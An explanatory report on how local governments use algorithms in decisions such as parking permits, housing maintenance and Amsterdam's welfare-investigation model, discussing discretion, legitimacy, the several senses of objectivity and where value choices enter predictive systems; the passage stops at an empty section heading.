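# Algorithmic decisions in local government: objectivity, legitimacy and the role of human judgement

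## What do local governments decide, and where do algorithms come in?

Local governments are the elected bodies, and their offices, that run towns, cities, districts and counties. The United States alone has more than 90,000 of them, according to *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021). They collect waste, maintain streets and social housing, arrange care for children and older people, plan land use and issue permits. Much of this work consists of decisions about people, and local governments now make many of those decisions with the help of computers.

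Algorithmic decision-making here means making a decision wholly or partly on the output of a computational procedure. The definition is deliberately broad, and its limits are disputed. In 2018 New York City convened a task force on automated decision systems, and Levy and colleagues report that its members argued for months over what counted as one, including whether an Excel spreadsheet did. Simple procedures are worth including because a few lines of old code that refuse a permit can matter more to a resident than an advanced model that drafts the council's letters.

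### Goals, rules and single cases

A residents' parking permit, the example used from here on, involves all three layers of local decision-making. In the top layer, an elected council sets goals. It decides how much of the street to give to residents' cars rather than to visitors, shops, cyclists or trees, much as it votes on a budget or adopts a development plan. The middle layer consists of rules and allocations, such as where the permit zones run, how many permits one address may hold, and who goes first on the waiting list. School catchment areas and priority lists for social housing also belong in this layer. The bottom layer is the individual case, in which a resident applies for a permit and the municipality must grant or refuse it.

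The Algorithm Register is a Dutch website where public bodies describe the algorithms they use. In the entry *Application for visitor parking permit* (2024), Haarlem, a city near Amsterdam, describes how its permit rules lead from national law to the individual application. National statutes allow the municipal council to adopt ordinances. The council has a Parking Ordinance, a set of Further Rules adds the detail, and a program applies the rules to each application.

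The layers overlap. An official who includes one street in a zone and leaves out the next is also deciding part of the goal, regardless of what is recorded in the council's minutes.

### What is particular to the local level

Most councillors in England and the Netherlands do the job part-time, alongside other work or in retirement, and depend on the council's professional staff (in England, its officers) to prepare decisions. An officer writes a report that sets out the options and usually recommends one, and the councillors then vote. An algorithm can therefore influence a decision in the top layer through a forecast or ranking in the officer's report, even if it has no part in the vote itself.

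Councils also delegate many decisions to their officers, within legal limits, because no committee could hear every permit application. In England, officers rather than planning committees decide the great majority of planning applications. So when a council automates decisions about individual cases, the software usually takes over work that elected politicians had already delegated to officers.

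Residents cannot easily go elsewhere. A driver who dislikes the parking rules cannot get a permit from another council without moving house. Levy and colleagues, writing about the United States, add that people with the least money deal with public agencies most, and that local algorithmic systems often affect them without notice or any chance to opt out. They explain that these systems attract local governments because budgets are tight, services are highly visible, and constituents can often trace a bad decision to one office or even one person. The prospect of doing more with less, and doing it objectively (a word with several senses), addresses both the tight budgets and the exposure to blame.

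### Four kinds of tool

Coded rules are the oldest kind of algorithm. A person writes down the outcome for each combination of facts in advance, and the program applies it. Utrecht has handled basic parking permits this way since July 2023. The Algorithm Register's *Parking permit* (2025) describes a decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no questions, that uses vehicle registration data and the applicant's name and address. The result is a permit, a refusal or a place on the waiting list. Applications too complicated for the tree go through a different process.

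Predictive scoring uses a rule learned from past cases rather than one written by hand. A training algorithm searches those cases for a pattern that links known facts to a later outcome, and the resulting model estimates the outcome for new cases. Lepone (2026), in *New AI tool could help councils flag risks in social housing*, reported that authorities in Cambridge were developing a predictive tool for the maintenance of social housing. Such a tool is attractive because a landlord that can tell which homes are likely to develop a problem can send someone before the tenant complains.

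An optimiser searches possible arrangements for the one that scores best on a stated objective, within stated limits. A city could use one to find the traffic signal timings that delay buses least without holding up everyone else for too long. Fenning (2026), in *AI in Local Government*, a stocktake for a British research programme, lists a planned trial in Glasgow that would use traffic lights to speed up buses. Setting school timetables and planning bus routes are problems of the same kind.

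Language models are trained on very large amounts of text and generate text in reply to a request. Councils use them to take minutes, translate and draft. Fenning records that planners in Greater Cambridge also use AI to summarise what residents and others write in consultations on the local plan, a use closer to decision-making.

These tools tend to affect different layers of decision-making. Coded rules and predictive scores mostly affect single cases, while an optimiser produces an allocation for a whole city at once. A language model that summarises thousands of consultation replies influences how goals are set, though the task appears only clerical.

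### How far councils have gone

The fullest figures for England come from *State of the Sector* (2025), a survey by the Local Government Association, which represents English councils. It ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and uses 104 responses from 317 councils (33 per cent). The association carried over about 31 of these responses from its survey a year earlier, because only 58 per cent of the 74 councils in that survey sent an update.

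Of the 104 councils, 95 per cent were using or exploring AI, but just over half of all respondents (52 per cent) said they were only beginning, and only 7 per cent considered themselves innovators. Among those using or exploring AI, 83 per cent had taken up generative systems, which include language models, and 20 per cent had taken up predictive ones. The work was largely internal. Of the councils that named a function, 84 per cent mentioned corporate tasks such as personnel, minutes and finance, 44 per cent adult social care, 19 per cent democratic services and 11 per cent licences and permits. When the Local Government Association asked about benefits, 12 per cent reported a gain in decision-making, 28 per cent called the gain negligible and 60 per cent did not know.

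Councils interested in AI were presumably more likely to reply, and the association itself warns against treating the results as representative of all councils. The survey also used a definition of AI that leans towards machine learning, so a council with a decision tree like Utrecht's might well have answered that it had no AI in its permit office. The figures therefore probably overstate the spread of AI and understate the spread of algorithmic decision-making.

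Fenning reviewed 101 published case studies of AI in councils and interviewed 35 people between October 2025 and February 2026. Generative AI was the largest category, with 30 cases, and councils named Microsoft's assistant Copilot more often than any other product. Customer service was the most common function, with 20 cases, while social care had 17. Some of the case studies describe pilots or plans, and councils seldom publish their failures, so the collection is better evidence of what councils try than of how common each use is. In the United States, WisBusiness' *Local government leaders report limited AI usage* (2026) reports a survey of city and village leaders in Wisconsin. About 49 per cent used AI occasionally, 16 per cent frequently and 13 per cent not at all. The places that used it occasionally or frequently had 7,403 inhabitants on average, against 2,279 for the others. Only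 2 per cent were applying AI to large and complex government problems.

### From advice to automation

How much a tool matters depends less on its type than on how its output is used. With decision support, the system gives a score, a ranking or a recommendation, and a person decides. Levy and colleagues describe one such tool in Santa Clara County, California, which uses data from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people's use of public services will cost the most in the coming year, so that the county can give them priority for permanent housing. With full automation, the output takes effect without a person deciding the case.

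Several arrangements lie between these two. A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve each output before it takes effect. How well this works as a safeguard depends heavily on the person. After a workshop with council staff, the University of Cambridge initiative ai@cam concluded in *What does it take for local government to use AI well?* (2026) that a nominal check is weak evidence that anyone is exercising judgement. Staff need enough knowledge to notice when something looks wrong, and the authority to step in.

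A council can also divide the work by outcome. Centric, which supplies software to Dutch municipalities, describes a system for residents' applications and notifications that can approve a case without an employee but can never refuse one. Unusual cases go into a queue for an official to review. The reason is presumably that a mistaken refusal harms the applicant more than a mistaken approval harms the municipality, though that will not hold for every kind of decision.

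Parking permits in Utrecht are closer to full automation. According to its entry in the Algorithm Register, the municipality chose not to involve an employee in each case because a basic permit is simple and has little impact on residents' lives. Staff check a random selection of outcomes, and an employee handles every objection. Yet the same entry lists, among the risks to prevent, an algorithm deciding entirely on its own without an employee to interpret the context, which is close to what normally happens. Haarlem fully automates its decisions on visitor permits, according to the register. The city points to the human assessment of objections as its form of human intervention, so only residents who object receive it.

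### Discretion, at the counter and in the design

What a person could add to such a case depends on discretion, the room a rule leaves an official to choose between lawful outcomes. Two Dutch municipalities (*gemeenten*) leave different amounts of room in their rules on parking permits. In Amersfoort, an application for a resident's first permit "wordt geweigerd" (is refused) if the address is on a list of homes with their own parking space, so the facts settle the outcome (Gemeente Amersfoort, 2025). In Alkmaar, the municipal executive "kan" (may) refuse a permit where there is parking on private land, which on paper leaves a choice (Gemeente Alkmaar, 2026). But the executive has exercised that discretion in advance by listing the excluded addresses, building by building, in the next paragraph of the rules, so an official who receives an application from one of those buildings has little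 left to decide.

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the classic account of discretion in front-line public services. Lipsky, an American political scientist, was writing about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public and have substantial freedom in how they treat each person. Because rules never fit every situation and caseloads are heavy, these workers develop routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these routines in effect become the policy. On this view, a council's policy on hardship is the way its welfare office treats the people who come to it.

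Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argue that computers moved officials' discretion elsewhere. Their main case is the Dutch student grant system. Officials once knew many of the students and judged each application individually, with results that could be kind or arbitrary. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education. Another decision gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The agency brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Each automated step required officials to standardise the step before it, and by the early 1980s they did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal, although they remained formally responsible. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in forms and the computer produced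 the decision. Later, students entered their own data.

Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. In the last, no employee handles routine cases, and the important choices fall to the system designers, lawyers and IT specialists who turn statutes into code. They must decide what a vague term means, and their answer then applies to everybody. The designers of the student grant system, for example, built in a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. A clerk who misreads a rule harms only the people that clerk serves, while the same mistake in software affects every applicant until someone notices. But the software's mistake is also consistent, and a single successful challenge can expose it.

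It is less clear how far this applies to local government. Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed if-then rules, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will follow. Both of their cases, student grants and traffic fines, are national. They also expect less pressure to automate where the work is spread over many independent agencies, as it is in local government. But one supplier can sell the same system to many municipalities, which weakens that last point. The theory fits parking permits well, but not decisions about a child's safety or a neighbourhood plan.

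Discretion does not move only from frontline staff to system designers. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2026) argue that AI redistributes it among frontline staff, managers and citizens. Automation removes choices from routine work, while better information can help an official use judgement in a complicated case. The paper is conceptual and its examples are illustrations, so it shows that this redistribution is possible more than that it is a trend.

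### Legitimacy and the parking permit

Normative legitimacy concerns whether a public body has the right to make and enforce a decision, for example whether a municipality may enforce a refusal that came from a decision tree. Perceived legitimacy is whether people believe that the body has that right, and researchers measure it with surveys and experiments. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same distinction between a prescriptive and a descriptive concept. A decision can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. Residents may be happy with quick permits issued under a rule the council had no power to make, and they may resent a refusal that is lawful and fair.

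Political scientists also divide legitimacy by its source. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, describes three types, the first two taken from the German scholar Fritz Scharpf. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and representation. In the permit example, residents elected the council that adopted the parking ordinance and can vote that council out. Output legitimacy comes from results, in this case whether the rules let people who live in the street find a space. Schmidt adds throughput legitimacy, which concerns what happens between the vote and the result. It depends on whether the process is efficient, transparent and open to consultation, and on whether someone is accountable for it. The permit process has some throughput legitimacy if a refused applicant can read the criteria, learn the reason and take an objection to an employee.

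Scharpf and Schmidt developed these ideas for the European Union, where the input comes mainly from national politics and much of the rest happens in Brussels. Similarly, a permit office gets its input legitimacy from the council. Automating the office affects throughput, and may improve one part of it while damaging another. Utrecht's own ethical assessment stresses that residents get an immediate answer and can plan their next step. However, nobody hears about an applicant's unusual circumstances unless the applicant objects. Automation also weakens the link to the council's vote if the designers have had to settle what the ordinance left vague.

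People do not necessarily value the three types separately. Engel reports a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money, paid 30 per cent of it in tax, and saw the tax go to one of ten organisations. They could pay to replace a random choice of recipient with a vote, and they paid more when the vote gave them more influence. Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly to get the result they preferred, although their payments look like a preference for input legitimacy, noting that most of them expected, correctly, that the others would choose recipients they themselves found acceptable. Students in a laboratory may behave differently from residents looking for a parking space, but the finding is a reason to be careful with surveys in which people say they want to be heard.

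## In what sense can an algorithm be objective?

A council that buys a scoring tool usually hopes that it will save time and be objective where staff are not. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, lists the hope for objectivity among the reasons governments adopt such systems, and connects it with an old unease about unelected officials using their own judgement to decide people's cases. Fontes and Jansen (2025), in *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities*, a research brief on Amsterdam, describe a style of city government that treats technology as a neutral source of evidence. They object that any model of a city reflects somebody's view of what matters in urban life.

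An algorithm can be objective in one sense but not in another, because people use "objective" to mean at least four different things. Procedural objectivity means that the same inputs give the same result, whoever applies the procedure. Impartiality means that nobody gets better or worse treatment because of who they are or whom they know. Accuracy means that a statement or prediction fits the facts. Value-freedom, which is much more demanding, means that the result depends on no choice about what matters or whose interests count.

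Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, first published in 2004, divides the word further, into eight senses. In every sense, calling something objective conveys "I endorse this and you should too", so a council that calls its software objective is asking residents for trust. Douglas sorts the senses by where one would look to find the basis for that trust.

| Where to look | Sense | What one would need to find |
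|---|---|---|
| Dealings with the world | Manipulable | The result works reliably as a tool for doing something else |
| | Convergent | Independent methods arrive at the same result |
| One person's reasoning | Detached | Wishes do not take the place of evidence |
| | Value-free | No values enter the reasoning at all |
| | Value-neutral | The reasoning takes a balanced position within a range of values |
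| A group's procedures | Procedural | Whoever carries out the procedure gets the same outcome |
| | Concordant | Competent observers agree without discussing it |
| | Interactive | People have argued the matter out and answered criticism |

Accuracy corresponds roughly to the manipulable and convergent senses, and impartiality overlaps with detachment. Douglas argues that no sense on the list reduces to another and that each is a matter of degree. A council confuses these senses when it announces that a program is free of bias because the supplier has shown that it gives the same score every time.

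### The same result, whoever applies the procedure

The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison traced the wish to take the person out of the procedure in their article *The Image of Objectivity* (1992) and their book *Objectivity* (2007). They studied scientific atlases, the books of pictures that show researchers in a field what its objects look like. Eighteenth-century atlas makers expected an expert to draw the typical plant or skeleton and leave out the peculiarities of individual specimens. In the nineteenth century, many scientists came to see that selection as a temptation and preferred photographs and self-recording instruments. Daston and Galison call this ideal mechanical objectivity. One of their examples is the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who for years drew the splashes of falling drops as symmetrical. When he photographed them in the 1890s, they turned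 out to be irregular.

Douglas finds three senses combined in mechanical objectivity: following rules, personal restraint, and a belief that interpretation gets in the way of reliable results. Its supporters discovered its limits in practice. A student cannot tell from an untouched X-ray alone which shadow is a tumour, and Daston and Galison describe how twentieth-century atlas makers returned to trained judgement for that reason.

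An algorithm can have a high degree of procedural objectivity, and a council can check this easily by submitting the same application twice, from two offices and on two days, and comparing the answers. Utrecht's decision tree for parking permits ought to pass. A language model that generates its words partly at random may fail, as may a system that the supplier has updated between the two runs. More often, though, the inconsistency arises before the program runs. If a housing officer has to enter whether a flat is in "fair" or "poor" condition, two officers may enter different things about the same flat. A proper test therefore has different officers assess the same flat, rather than resubmitting one completed form.

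People are less consistent in their judgements than they suppose. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, collects evidence of what it calls noise, the unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be identical. At one insurance company, underwriters independently set premiums for the same sample cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent. In the public sector, one judge at the immigration court in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. The judges heard different applicants, so the comparison is less clean than the insurance exercise, but chance differences in their cases could hardly explain such a gap.

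The person affected by a decision cannot see noise, because any single decision may look reasonable. A resident who is refused help with heating costs does not find out that another officer would have approved it. This is the best argument for procedural objectivity in a municipality, and it holds even where the coded rule is no better than the average official's judgement. But a program with a mistake in it would still pass the test of procedural objectivity.

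### No favours

A permit program has no field for whether the applicant is friends with the parking manager. This is an advantage in a small town, where officials and applicants may well know each other. A council can test whether the program is impartial by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or in some other detail that should be irrelevant, and comparing the outcomes.

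In *Inventing a democratic vocabulary to free us from the tyranny of experts*, Forth builds a democratic argument on this point. Forth has developed prototypes of algorithmic tools for local government and is openly enthusiastic about them. Forth treats algorithmic decision-making as another name for a rules-based system, in which elected politicians help to set the rules, the public criticises them and an impartial judge interprets them. Forth calls the alternative "a secretive local club". People do not want planning permission to depend on which neighbour drinks with the councillor. They would also rather have a written policy on school places, with an appeals process that can check whether the council applied it correctly, than a school that picks children for unstated reasons.

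The argument is strong for rules of this kind because the comparison is with what officials actually do. Residents cannot read an official's private habits in any document, and nobody voted for them. A written rule can be read, tested on invented cases before it takes effect, and changed at the next council meeting. The argument is weaker for a predictive score, because councillors may have approved the purchase of the model but did not set the weights that a training algorithm found in old records. Publication also achieves less than one might expect. Forth concedes that almost nobody correctly understands the points systems for social housing, but thinks most people are content with them anyway.

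Even when a rule is applied impartially, the rule itself may favour some people. Many English councils give the children who live nearest priority for places at popular schools. Software can measure the distance to the metre and ignore the parents' names, but families who can afford a house next to a good school will still do better. A predictive model may favour some people because of how its data were collected. If officials used to investigate one neighbourhood more than others, the records will contain more offences from that neighbourhood, and a model trained on them is likely to score its residents as riskier. Green reports that many algorithms used by governments have turned out to be biased against women, minorities and people on low incomes. Swapping the names on two applications would not reveal such bias, so an auditor would have to compare outcomes and errors between groups.

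Douglas defines detachment as not letting one's wishes replace the evidence. Software has no wishes, but the people who build, sell and commission it do. For example, a department that has already announced the savings from a new tool is not well placed to judge whether the tool works.

### Right about the facts

Researchers have studied accuracy for longer than any other sense in which an algorithm might be objective. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed some twenty studies that compared expert judgement with statistical formulas in predicting outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. The formulas nearly always did at least as well as the experts.

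Four decades later, Grove and Meehl drew on 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. They compared two ways of combining information, whatever its source. In the clinical method, an expert thinks about the facts and perhaps discusses them with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or other fixed procedure turns the same kind of facts into a prediction. Those facts can include a human interviewer's ratings, so the mechanical method can still use human observation. Grove and Meehl concluded that the mechanical method was almost always at least as good as the clinical one.

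In a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) published in 2000, William Grove and colleagues found that mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate than expert judgement on average. Depending on how they counted, mechanical prediction did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, and the experts did so in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two performed about equally well. More experienced experts fared no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when they had interview material to work with. Noise is part of the explanation, since a person who gives different answers on identical files must be wrong at least once. Even a simple formula can work well. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that adding up a few relevant factors with equal weights, which a council could do on paper, often beats expert judgement.

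Meehl allowed for one kind of exception. A formula may predict, on good evidence, that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Officials do meet cases like this, where the form has no place for a rare and decisive fact. But people tend to see such exceptions more often than they occur.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to local government, because most of the 136 studies come from psychology and medicine. Closer to public administration, Green cites work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues on bail in New York City, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. They estimated that following a model's risk scores could reduce crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people. This estimate comes from a simulation. Nobody could observe what the jailed defendants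 would have done at home, so the researchers inferred it by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Green also cites evidence of high error rates in algorithms that governments have used in policing, education and welfare. The comparative research shows what a well-made formula can achieve, but a council still has to find out whether its own algorithm is well made.

Some outcomes may also be hard for anyone to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, with results published in 2020, 160 research teams used detailed data on more than 4,000 American families to try to predict six later outcomes, including eviction and school grades. The best models did little better than a simple one with four variables. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what such competitions can establish, treats this result as an important caveat for algorithmic policy and advises governments to expect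 models to have low accuracy on average and to do consistently badly for large groups of people.

An algorithm can be accurate, but this is harder to show than procedural objectivity. The council needs cases that were not used to build the model, preferably from its own area, and outcomes recorded by someone who had not looked at the score. If surveyors visited only the homes that the Cambridge tool for social housing maintenance scored highly, the landlord would learn about false alarms but never about the damp flats that the model missed. It would have to inspect some low-scoring homes as well. An independent check of this kind, perhaps with moisture meters or tenants' own reports, is what Douglas means by convergent objectivity. Accuracy also makes sense only where there is a fact to be right about, such as whether a flat is damp. No survey can establish the correct share of a street for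 residents' parking.

### Why officials turn to numbers

Theodore Porter, an American historian of science, argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numbers where their authority is weak and outsiders can challenge them, not necessarily where their judgement is least accurate. Appointed officials cannot point to an election victory, so an impersonal calculation helps defend them against charges of bias or whim. In one of Porter's cases, the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, made its cost-benefit analyses stricter and more uniform as railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its projects. Victorian actuaries in Britain were trusted more, and could tell Parliament that the soundness of an insurance company was a matter for professional judgement.

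The thesis predicts that a municipality will use fixed numerical rules where officers decide and those who lose out can appeal, and looser practices where the decision-makers have a mandate or nobody can object. English councils fit this fairly well. They allocate school places by measured distance, and parents can appeal a refusal to an independent panel. They allocate social housing by points or bands. By contrast, Forth observes that residents do not know why some streets have their garden waste collected and others do not. There is no appeal panel for these decisions. Councillors, who have a mandate, can settle a budget by vote without a formula.

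Some cases complicate Porter's explanation. A national code obliges English admission authorities to use criteria that are fair, clear and objective, so the choice to measure distance did not come from nervous local officials, though Porter could answer that the code itself reflects distrust of them. Social workers face scrutiny from courts, inspectors and newspapers, yet in England they still rely mainly on professional assessment in child protection. Utrecht said it automated basic parking permits because they are simple and have little impact. The number of similar cases that local governments handle probably explains the spread of rules at least as well as the weakness of officials does.

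Porter's thesis explains why officials like to call a number objective, but leaves open whether they are right to. A calculation that officials adopt to defend themselves may still be a good one. In an endorsement of the book, Daston stressed this more favourable side of Porter's account, in which experts use numbers as a concession to openness rather than as a smoke screen. That is true of a points system, because applicants can add up the points, but not of a score from a model whose workings the supplier keeps secret. Officials can still defend a decision by citing such a score, but the public can no longer check it.

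### The cost of being wrong

Few people would deny that values enter when a council sets its goals, but a common view is that the model itself only establishes facts. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) answers a similar claim about science. Rudner thought the usual arguments against value-free science were too weak, and offered another. Its defenders could admit that scientists choose their topics and have prejudices, and still insist that the scientific method is free of values.

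Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, and that is an ethical question. In Rudner's example, we would demand much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

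Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, develops the argument using the philosopher Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk", the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The error can be a false positive, which accepts an untrue hypothesis, or a false negative, which rejects a true one. With a given test, reducing one kind of error increases the other, and reducing both requires a better test. Douglas notes that researchers often do not choose the balance deliberately, but take it from the custom of their field or from their statistical software.

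A housing team with uncertain evidence about damp is in the same position. A false alarm wastes a surveyor's morning, but missing a real problem can be far worse. In 2020, a two-year-old boy, Awaab Ishak, died in Rochdale, near Manchester, after long exposure to mould in a social housing flat. A team aware of this risk will send a surveyor even on fairly weak evidence. The balance is different when a false alarm also harms someone, as in Amsterdam's model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. A council that keeps a supplier's default setting has accepted a view on how the two errors compare, probably without discussing it.

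Whether a flat is damp remains a question of fact. Douglas agrees with Hempel that a value judgement is not evidence for or against a hypothesis, so wanting a flat to be dry is no evidence that it is. Values help to decide how much evidence is enough. Even so, Dressel (2022) reports that many specialists now reject the older ideal of value-freedom, some as impossible and others as undesirable, and counts inductive risk among the most prominent reasons.

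### Can the expert just report a probability?

The main reply came early, in Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, and concluded that scientists should therefore not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to inoculate a child and a vet wants to inoculate a pet monkey. The probability that the batch is safe could be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child. The doctor and the vet could each use that probability to decide, whereas a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would not suit both.

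Jeffrey uses the example of a frozen lake to show how probabilities and values combine in a decision. Suppose the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad. Weighting each outcome by its likelihood gives 4 − 1 = 3, so one should skate. If a soaking were five times as bad, the sum would be 4 − 5 = −1, and one should stay on the bank. The decision changes even though the probability that the ice will hold is the same in both cases.

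A tool that reports a 30 per cent chance of damp is more useful to a council landlord than one that shows a red flag, because the landlord can use the same figure to decide whether to send a leaflet, send a surveyor or move the tenants out. Reporting the probability also leaves the value judgement to people who can be held accountable for it.

But reporting a probability only moves the judgement, because somebody still has to decide whether 30 per cent is enough to act on. Under full automation, no doctor or vet receives the figure. The cut-off is in the code, and whoever put it there made the decision that Jeffrey wanted to keep out of the expert's hands. Even with decision support, a busy officer may start at the top of a list sorted by score and stop when the day is over, so that the standard of evidence depends on the number of surveyors.

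Reporting a probability also involves such judgements. Rudner had objected in advance that announcing a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is the right one. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but conceded that the objection was one of the most serious difficulties for the view, and possibly fatal. Douglas makes the more practical objection that researchers take inductive risks long before they have a result, when they choose a method and decide what counts as data. In the studies Douglas examines of dioxin, a toxic chemical, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed tumours. Someone who builds a damp model must likewise decide whether "slight staining" in an old inspection report counts as damp. That decision affects the 30 per cent figure the landlord sees, and few landlords will know that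 anyone made it.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* points out that a government can be wrong in either direction about whether life outcomes are predictable. If it wrongly believes they are unpredictable, it may give up useful and more consistent help. If it wrongly believes they are predictable, it may waste money and harm the people it meant to benefit.

### Objective in several senses, value-free in none

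Douglas would drop value-freedom from the meanings of objectivity, because hiding a value judgement does not get rid of it. Rudner had already proposed a replacement, under which objectivity consists at least partly in being precise about which value judgements an inquiry has made. A council can meet that standard by publishing the cut-off, the reasons for it and the number of mistakes of each kind that it expects.

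An algorithm can also aim for value-neutrality, a considered position between competing values. Douglas thinks this suits legitimate disagreements, such as whether a town's industrial jobs justify the industry's harm to health and the environment. A midpoint would be wrong if the values at one end of the range were racist. An algorithm can help by showing the results of weighting the values in several ways, although someone must choose which weightings to show. Interactive objectivity is also possible if outsiders can examine the system and their criticism sometimes leads to changes. Douglas suggests that values themselves could become objective in this sense after open debate in a diverse group. Software could at most supply material for that debate.

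Even a well-tested system depends on value judgements. Two neighbouring towns might allocate social housing by computer, one giving priority to families who have lived there longest and the other to those in the worst conditions. Suppose each program gives the same result whenever it is run on the same application, ignores personal connections and uses accurate information. A family that has just arrived from an overcrowded flat elsewhere would still be near the bottom of the first town's list and near the top of the second's, and further testing of the programs would not show which town had chosen the better rule.

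## Where do value choices enter a predictive system?

The two towns in the housing example had written their priorities into their rules, where residents could find them. In a predictive model, the priorities are spread across several design decisions: what the model should predict, which old cases to train it on, which facts about a person to use, how high a score must be before anyone acts on it, and what counts as a fair result. Each decision affects which residents are investigated, even though these decisions look technical and data scientists often make them.

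Amsterdam's Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, is probably the best-documented municipal case. The city began designing it in 2019, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it the same year. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project. Most of the figures come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' account of its analysis. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and gave them the totals. The officials could not exactly reproduce all of their own earlier results, but the differences did not change the overall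 findings.

### What the city hoped for

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can refer doubtful ones to the investigations department. Investigators may ask for bank statements, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. The investigation may delay payments. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, told journalists that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

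The city wanted a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. It was meant to send fewer people to investigators, with a larger share of investigations finding a real problem, and to show less bias than the caseworkers did. Officials projected savings of €2.4 million a year. They also expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection, since catching mistakes at the start prevents months of benefit payments that someone must later repay.

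They had reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles for childcare benefits. This was part of a scandal in which nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021.

### What to predict

To train a model, its builders need a label, meaning a recorded answer, for every past case. Smart Check's label was whether an application had been "investigation-worthy", which is broader than fraud because a forgotten savings account and a deliberate lie may both merit a closer look. The city admitted that its labelling left room for subjective interpretation.

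Rotterdam made a different choice. Between 2017 and 2021, the city used a model to score people who were already receiving welfare. An earlier investigation by Lighthouse Reports found that the model's "yes fraud" or "no fraud" label covered accidental breaches of the rules as well as deliberate ones, so someone who misread a form could get the same label as someone who hid a job. A model trained on such labels may well give people high fraud scores because they show signs of trouble with paperwork.

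The choice of label also depends on what the city wants to do with the prediction. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally and became one of Smart Check's main critics, asked why the municipality did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such an algorithm could use much the same techniques. An official who looks for overpayments but not underclaiming has decided that overpayments matter more, at least for this project.

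In a related conclusion about Rotterdam, an independent committee advised that the purpose of a check should determine which facts a city may use to select people for it (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, published by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit). Low literacy makes mistakes on a form more likely. A city that intends to help people correct their forms therefore has a good reason to look for applicants who read poorly, but selecting them for a strict check puts a vulnerable group under suspicion. The committee rejected low literacy as a criterion because it assumed a strict check, which was closer to existing practice.

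### Which cases to learn from

Smart Check was trained on data from about 3,400 past investigations by city employees. Sennay Ghebreab, director of the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, whom the city consulted, warned that such data carry old biases into the model. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to predict more wrongdoing by that group.

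Past investigations also provide no information about people who were never investigated, which is the same problem as with the uninspected flats. The problem was large in Amsterdam, where more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with.

A city could fill the gap by investigating a random sample. El Aazani and colleagues recommend doing so continuously because it helps to break feedback loops. In these loops, a model trained on lopsided records sends investigators back to the same group, which makes the next set of records more lopsided. But a random sample means that people who have given no cause for suspicion must show their bank statements to improve the model. Statisticians can say how much the city would learn from each sample size, but how many of these people it may investigate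 for that purpose is a question of fairness between residents.

### Which facts about a person to use

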